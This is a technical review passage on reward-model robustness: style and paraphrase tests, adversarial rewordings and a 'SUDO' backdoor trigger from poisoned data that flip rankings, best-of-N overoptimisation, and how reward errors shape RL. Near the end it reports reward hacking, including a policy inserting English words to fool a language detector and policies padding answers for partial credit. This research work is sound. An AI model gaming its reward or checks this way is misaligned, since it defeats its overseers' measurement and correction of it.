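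They tried to weaken the link without collecting new data. They first trained a reward model on the Skywork preference data and sampled many slightly altered versions of its parameters. If the versions that fit a training pair better also tended to do better on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, that pair was a candidate for more weight. They then calculated a weight for every pair, meant to make the model worse on easy comparisons and better on hard ones, and retrained the model with those weights. A second set of weights used fifteen targets instead of three, with separate ones for chat, code, maths and two kinds of safety prompt. The table gives average percentages over five training runs of a model built on Gemma 2 9B.

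| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three targets, the model gained 14 points on RM-Bench's hard comparisons and lost 14 on the easy ones, while its score on the normal ones fell slightly. Style affected its scores less, but it got no better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. With fifteen targets, it gained slightly overall on RM-Bench and lost 4 points on RewardBench 2. RM-Bench isn't an independent test of this method, because the weights were calculated to change the scores on it.

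These results are from 2026, but the base model and training data are from 2024. Wang and colleagues report that a different series of reward models is the most robust to length and formatting on RM-Bench. Those models have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and were trained on 26 million selected pairs. They are probably the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, so the older Skywork model's low hard scores shouldn't be applied to its successors.

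### Same meaning, different wording

RM-Bench changes the style of one answer relative to the other. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters pairs from the first RewardBench in 28 ways, mostly applying the same change to both answers so that neither should gain an advantage. One example is a request for two animal species that live in the ocean, where the chosen answer is "Dolphin and shark" and the rejected one lists three animals.

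| Kind of change | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fixed templates | Put ten quotation marks around each text; add spaces around punctuation; paste the correct answer above the prompt with an instruction to ignore it |
| Noise like that in real use | Paraphrase; translate into Spanish and back five times; add typing errors; delete a word |
| Changes for one subject | Rename variables in code; add the comment "bad" to every line of both programs; swap the format of the final answers in maths |

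Wu and colleagues tested seven classifiers and three generative judges, all near the top of RewardBench. When they changed the original pairs, accuracy fell for both types, in many cases below chance. The classifier with the highest accuracy on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes.

In RewardBench's maths pairs, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats doesn't change the mathematics, but in one case it lowered accuracy from above 95% to 73%. The format must therefore have decided the ranking for at least 22% of the pairs, or about 100 if all 447 maths pairs were included. An accuracy of 73% is still well above chance, but the human style of the correct solutions may account for some of it.

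Some of the other changes are less fair tests. Deleting a random word can remove a "not", and a reward model's mistakes might be excusable when the answer is pasted above the prompt. Ordinary paraphrasing did much less damage. In a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained themselves, it lowered scores by 5 to 7 points in three of RewardBench's four categories and by 12 in Safety, while the other changes lowered them by 9 to 22 points on average.

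Two facts help reconcile this with the prompt-substitution test, in which rewording the prompt alone had little effect. Wu and colleagues also paraphrased the answers, and a small shift in score can reverse the ranking of two answers with close scores, as the Schrödinger's cat example shows.

### Training for similar scores on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues' remedy is to penalise a reward model for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. They trained on the ratings in HelpSteer2, so the ordinary loss is the squared distance between the score and the rating $t$. With a paraphrase $\tilde y$ of the answer $y$, the new loss is

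$$\big(s(x,y)-t\big)^2+\alpha\big(s(x,y)-s(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is 10. If an answer with a rating of 3 scores 3 and its paraphrase scores 2, the first term is 0 and the second is 10. A gap of one point between paraphrases therefore costs as much as missing the rating by 3.2 points. The table shows accuracy before and after the changes to the pairs.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary training | With the paraphrase penalty |
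|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Wu and colleagues point out that the penalty roughly halves the drop on Chat Hard, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. But more than half of that improvement comes from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original pairs. Accuracy on the changed pairs rose by only 3.6 points. In Safety, the new model is less accurate on both the original and the changed pairs.

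Oddly, training on paraphrases hardly helped with paraphrases in Chat Hard, where the drop shrank from 6.6 to 6.4 points. Nearly all the improvement was on the other changes, where the drop shrank from 17.1 to 8.9 points. Wu and colleagues see this as a sign that the method generalises well. It does at least seem to make scores less sensitive to odd characters and inserted text.

The penalty might also make a reward model less sensitive to errors. The stale-bread answer with "slowest" in place of "fastest" is closer in wording to the correct answer than most paraphrases are. A model trained to give similar texts similar scores could therefore score the wrong answer almost as high as the correct one, which may be one reason for the lower accuracy on the original pairs. Testing the model on one-word errors before and after this training would show whether this happens.

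### Measuring weaker preferences

Accuracy changes only when a ranking flips. If typing errors in the prompt reduce a margin from 2 to 0.5, the Bradley-Terry probability drops from 88% to 62% and the pair still counts as correct. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, measure these smaller losses. For each pair, they subtract the probability after a change from the probability before it. If $\overline{\Delta M}$ is the average drop over $N$ pairs, they calculate

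$$\hat e=\frac{\overline{\Delta M}}{\operatorname{SD}(\Delta M)},\qquad \hat t=\hat e\sqrt{N}.$$

The effect size $\hat e$ measures how severe the weakness is, and $\hat t$ is the statistic for testing whether it could be due to chance. If a change had no systematic effect, each difference would be equally likely to be a rise or a drop. The test therefore randomly flips the signs of the differences many times and counts how often $\hat t$ is at least as large as in the real data.

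Suppose the probability drops by 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 points on five pairs. The average is 12, the standard deviation is 6.3 and the effect size is 1.9. Of the 32 ways to assign signs to these five numbers, only the one with five drops gives a $\hat t$ this large, so the p-value is 1/32, or 3%. The test would detect a weakness even if all five rankings were still correct.

Zang and colleagues apply ten kinds of change, including noise in the prompt and differences in response style. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time, so they use a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the weaknesses found. A reward model fails a scenario only if the drop is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a user-set limit. They report that the method finds hidden weaknesses in existing reward models, and that these weaknesses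 affect the language models trained with those reward models.

The effect size depends on how uniform the drop is as well as how large. A drop of 1 point with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives an effect size of 2, while a drop of 20 points with a standard deviation of 40 gives only 0.5. A change that raises half the probabilities and lowers the other half by the same amount would average zero and pass, although it could flip many rankings. The result also depends on the scale of the scores. When a margin falls from 8 to 6, the probability barely moves from 99.97%, but if all the scores are a tenth as large, it drops from 69% to 65%.

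### Searching for a rewording that flips the ranking

*reWordBench* and *Reward Auditor* use changes chosen in advance. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead describes a search for changes that work, along with two simpler attacks.

| What changes | How | Example of a flipped ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of both answers | GPT-4o rewords the tokens that affect the score most, and repeats this until the ranking flips | Advice to someone who drinks to feel better falls below a reply that welcomes the drinking |
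| A phrase at the end of each answer | A warning after the correct answer, praise after the wrong one | "July 4, 1776" overtakes 2 August as the date when the Declaration of Independence was signed |
| One word in the prompt | The word "SUDO", which poisoned training data has turned into a trigger | Georgia overtakes California as the state that grows the most peaches |

A search that continues until it succeeds shows that a harmful rewording exists, but not how often ordinary users would write one. The rewordings also aren't always neutral. The reworded advice about alcohol begins with "Wow", which is a strange tone for the subject. A person who didn't know the date might also rate the answer lower after reading the added warning that it may be misleading. The trigger word works only on a deliberately poisoned reward model.

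To see what these changes do inside a reward model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Changes that flipped a ranking activated an unusual set of features, and a small classifier could recognise the flipped pairs much better from the features than from the raw internal state.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports that two fixes greatly reduce wrong rankings on tests of harmful answers and false claims, without retraining the reward model. The first, called steering, finds the features whose activity rises most under the changes and multiplies them by zero or a negative number whenever the model scores an answer. The second trains a small add-on to correct the score. Steering selects its features from examples of known changes, so it may not help with other kinds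 of changes.

### Who wrote the answer, and which errors the tests cover

Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly prefer text from their own base model. This can't explain the chat results in RM-Bench, because GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair. For the harmful prompts, an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the wrong answers, so reward models built on Llama could in principle favour those answers. However, the older Skywork model, which is built on Llama, ranked nearly all the safety pairs correctly.

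Only some of these results are broken down by type of error.

| Source | How the results are divided | Separate result for an error type? |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Chat, maths, code, safety | Yes, for factual errors (chat) and wrong solutions (maths and code) |
| Wang and colleagues | Mainly easy, normal and hard | Not in the main results |
| Wu and colleagues | RewardBench category and kind of change | Only for wrong maths solutions, through the format swap |
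| Zang and colleagues | Kind of change | No |
| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | Harmful answers and false claims | Yes, for false claims |
| Malik and colleagues, on a model's own text | Language model that wrote the answer | No |

None of these studies gives separate results for off-topic answers or broken instructions. Both occur in the pairs that Wu and colleagues altered. About half of Chat Hard consists of answers to a different question, and the answer with three ocean animals breaks an instruction to name two. But the published accuracies combine these pairs with others, so off-topic answers could account for most of a 16.6-point drop on Chat Hard or almost none of it.

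## What does a misranked error do to answer selection and training?

Overrating a wrong answer does harm only if the policy writes answers of that kind. When a reward model picks one answer out of many, even a rare kind of wrong answer can be chosen, because only the highest score counts. In training, the effect depends on how often the policy writes such answers, so a rare kind may have almost no effect at first.

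In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The language model doesn't change. Because all the answers belong to one prompt, a constant added to every score for that prompt can't affect which answer is chosen. Such constants could matter when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled answers to different prompts.

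In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained (the policy) writes answers and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then updates the policy to make answers with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy close to its starting point. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used algorithm of this kind.

### One overrated answer among sixteen

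Suppose a policy writes 16 answers to the egg question. Eight are correct and score between 2 and 3. Seven give the wrong boiling time and score between 0 and 1. The last one has three sentences instead of one and scores 3.5. Pairing each correct answer with each of the other eight gives 64 pairs, and the reward model ranks 56 of them (87.5%) correctly. But it selects the three-sentence answer, because that answer has the highest score.

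Another reward model might put one correct answer first and the other seven below all the wrong ones. It would rank only 8 of the 64 pairs correctly but would still select a correct answer.

Larger N makes it more likely that an overrated error turns up. If each answer independently has a 2% chance of containing an error that outscores every correct answer, selection returns such an error with probability

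$$1-(1-0.02)^N.$$

This is 2% for a single answer, 28% for 16 answers and 73% for 64.

Best-of-N sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of N answers, can favor wrong answers even if they score lower on average. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models the selection as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. Suppose correct and wrong answers are equally common and their scores are normally distributed. Correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Only 0.13% of correct answers score above 4, compared with 2.3% of wrong ones, so wrong answers are about 17 times as common at that level. Taking the higher-scoring of two answers is more accurate than picking one at random, but taking the highest-scoring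 of thousands would mostly return wrong answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites a 2023 study that observed this pattern in practice, with performance rising and then falling as N grew.

### Do benchmark scores predict selection?

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick from 16 answers per prompt. The prompts came from seven tests of maths, programming, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and general chat. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average results of their picks.

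Factuality had the highest correlation of the six parts. The Math part was especially good at predicting results in maths and programming. Correlations were lower for Focus and for Ties, which tests whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally correct answers. Malik and colleagues explain that none of the seven tests directly measures these skills. The low correlation for Focus therefore shows only that detecting off-topic answers made little difference on these tests, and it may still be useful elsewhere.

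Two of their reward models, both built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, show how a high Focus score can make the average misleading.

| | Skywork data, two passes | Tulu data, one pass |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 average | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| Focus | 93.7 | 59.8 |
| Factuality | 62.9 | 70.3 |
| Average result of best-of-16 selection | 50.0 | 53.6 |

The model trained on Skywork data has the higher average, largely because of its 34-point lead on Focus, but it picks worse answers. A policy solving a maths problem probably seldom answers a different question, so the reward model would have few off-topic answers to reject.

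The 0.87 correlation also depends on which models were used. Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to write the answers because stronger ones got so many right that the choice of reward model mattered less. Including very bad reward models can also raise the correlation. Among 17 reward models with individually published results, it is about 0.9, but it drops to about 0.7 without the three worst, which were trained on reversed preferences.

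### Do they predict training?

Malik and colleagues also used those 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. For comparison, direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model, raised its average to 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, trained on Tulu data or both mixtures | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
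| Tulu-based, trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, trained on Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Very bad reward models produced worse policies, but policy results levelled off once the reward model scored above about 50 on RewardBench 2. The best policy scored 60.7, and it was trained with a reward model that scored only 55.6. Each figure is for the best checkpoint of a run, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

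The three Llama-based reward models were the best at selecting answers but barely improved the policy in PPO. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu policy share the same base model, so the mismatch is in their later training, not the model family. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues changed the strength of the penalty. The two reward models trained only on Skywork data also did worse, possibly because their training prompts differed from those used in PPO.

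It is unclear why the later training matters so much. One possible reason is that best-of-16 tests a reward model only on answers the starting policy generates, while PPO moves the policy towards answers it used to generate rarely. A reward model could score the starting policy's usual answers well but overrate some of the rarer ones.

### Which reward errors harm training?

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied this mathematically for policy-gradient methods, the group of algorithms that includes PPO. In their simplest case, there is one prompt, and making one answer more likely doesn't directly favour any similar answer. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy writes answer $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward and $V$ is the policy's average reward, the quantity $z_y$ that determines the answer's probability changes at the rate

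$$\frac{dz_y}{dt}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big).$$

An answer therefore gets a strong push only if it is fairly common and its reward is far from the average. The table applies the formula to the starting values of one of their experiments. The last column shows what happens if the mediocre answer wrongly gets a reward of −1.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Push with true rewards | Push with the error |
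|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 1 | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Bad (three answers together) | 45% | −1 | −0.45 | −0.045 |

Accurate rewards push the policy toward the mediocre answer eight times as strongly as toward the correct one. In the experiment, the policy trained on them concentrated on the mediocre answer and got stuck there, while the policy trained on the wrong reward went straight to the correct answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay from accurate rewards can be arbitrarily long if the correct answer is rare enough at the start. But if the two answers are alike, learning the mediocre one can help the policy learn the correct one.

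They sort reward errors as follows.

| Reward error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer gets a higher reward than the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn the bad answer |
| A bad answer, more common than the best one, gets a middling reward | Harmful: the policy may get stuck on it |
| An answer gets a wrong reward that is still below the policy's starting average | Usually harmless, unless it is the best answer |
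| A very rare answer gets a wrong reward | Harmless |
| A mediocre answer, more common than the best one, gets a low reward | Can help: the policy doesn't get stuck on it |

The proof that reward errors on rare answers are harmless covers only extremely rare answers. For answers represented by vectors of length 1, one unit of training time and the largest possible reward error, the answer's initial probability must be below about one in 2.2 million to guarantee that the error changes the policy by no more than 1%. This limit shrinks exponentially with longer training. Errors on more common answers may also be harmless, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

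### Testing the theory on language models

Ordinary accuracy counts every misranked pair equally. Shang and colleagues' alternative doesn't count a misranking if the rejected answer scores below the policy's average for that prompt. For example, if the chosen answer scores 1, the rejected one 1.5 and the policy's answers average 2, training will tend to make both less likely, so their order matters little.

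One study trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, with three runs per combination, and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the standard of quality. The new measure usually predicted the gains from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help, which counts somewhat against the idea that rare errors don't matter. However, Shang and colleagues adjusted the probabilities for length, which may have hidden much of the difference between common and rare answers.

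Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a worse predictor than accuracy on answer pairs for the training prompts. Language models other than the policy wrote the answers in both cases, so the comparison doesn't test how well reward models judge the policy's own answers. Shang and colleagues attribute the difference to the prompts, since a reward model's errors on unfamiliar prompts may have little to do with its errors during training. Two of the reward models used to train Llama 3.2 3B Instruct illustrate this.

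| | RM-Gemma-2B | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2, labels from ArmoRM | 38.7% | 72.0% |
| Accuracy on pairs for training prompts | 77.8% | 79.6% |
| Gain in ArmoRM score | 0.329 | 0.238 |
| Wins against the starting policy, GPT-4 as judge | 76.9% | 67.7% |

The large gap on RewardBench 2 almost disappears on the training prompts, and the reward model that does worse on both measures produces the better policy. But it matters how quality is measured. When Shang and colleagues used the Skywork model in the table to measure the quality of a smaller Llama policy, RM-Gemma-2B produced the second-smallest of the 13 gains, and the five other Skywork-V2 models produced the largest.

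The same reward model can also have opposite effects on different policies. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward ranked 82.8% of the pairs for the training prompts correctly. It produced the largest gain in ArmoRM score for OLMo-2-1B, but Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, after training with it, won only 0.9% of comparisons with its starting version. The pairs and the reward model's mistakes on them were the same in both cases, so accuracy on those pairs could not have predicted both outcomes. The Llama policy may have been more likely to write the kind of answer that this reward model overrates.

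### Partial credit

Shang and colleagues tested whether rewarding mediocre answers, such as those that meet only one of two requirements, slows learning. They added the same two IFBench constraints to 4,000 prompts and trained Qwen3-1.7B with either a reward of half a point for each constraint met or a reward of one point only for meeting both. In one version, the answer had to start with a verb, and each word after that had to start with the letter that follows the previous word's first letter in the alphabet.

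When the policy already met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only fully correct answers could teach it both. When the two constraints were about equally hard at the start, both reward schemes tended to work well.

In this experiment, rewarding only answers that met both constraints worked in about half the runs, and in the others the policy learned neither. If 0.1% of answers meet both constraints, a group of 96 has only a 9% chance of containing one that does. When none does, all 96 get zero reward and the policy has nothing to learn from. For some other pairs of constraints, partial credit taught both while the stricter reward failed.

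A reward model's score works like partial credit when an otherwise good answer breaks one rule and still scores above the policy's average. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, saw a similar problem with science questions. They used different rewards to train a policy on 100,000 open-ended questions, then tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

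| Reward | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 47.5 |
| Right-or-wrong verdict from a generative judge | 42.7 |
| Weighted list of criteria | 48.7 |
| Weighted criteria plus a check of the final answer | 50.8 |

When the reward depended only on the criteria, the policy wrote overlong answers that earned partial credit without solving the problem. Adding the correctness of the final answer to the weighted average helps, but wrong answers can still earn partial credit. If the final answer carries half the total weight, a wrong answer that meets every criterion gets the same reward as a correct answer that meets none.

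The right-or-wrong verdict did worst, which Chen and colleagues attribute to wrong answers that the judge accepted. Shang and colleagues used programs to check their constraints, so a strict reward may work well only when the check is reliable.

### How often the policy makes the error

The initial push toward an error is its frequency multiplied by how far it scores above average. Suppose 20% of a policy's answers break a length limit and score 0.5 above average, while 0.1% are off-topic and score 2 above average. The pushes are 0.1 and 0.002, so the push toward the length violation is 50 times larger even though the reward model overrates it less.

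Instruction violations are probably the most harmful of the three error types for a policy like Tulu 3 8B, because reward models miss them most often on RewardBench 2 and the Tulu model broke most of the word and format rules in IFBench. Off-topic answers probably matter least, because good reward models usually catch them and policies seldom write them. Factual errors should matter most on subjects the policy knows poorly. These are inferences, since neither Malik and colleagues nor Shang and colleagues measured the effect of each error type on training.

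Errors would do less damage if they were spread evenly over all wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers right-or-wrong rewards whose mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct. If $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers that get a reward and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that don't, the training signal shrinks by the factor

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

With error rates of 20% and 10%, $J$ is 0.7, so the policy's training signal is weaker but still points in the right direction. But a reward model that overrates one type of error gives the policy an incentive to make that error more often.

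An error that is too rare to matter at the start of training may also become common later if the reward favours it strongly enough. In an experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the checker rejected every answer in English, including correct ones. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, but this share fell quickly as the Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese. An OLMo policy instead learned to insert repetitive English words that fooled the language detector.
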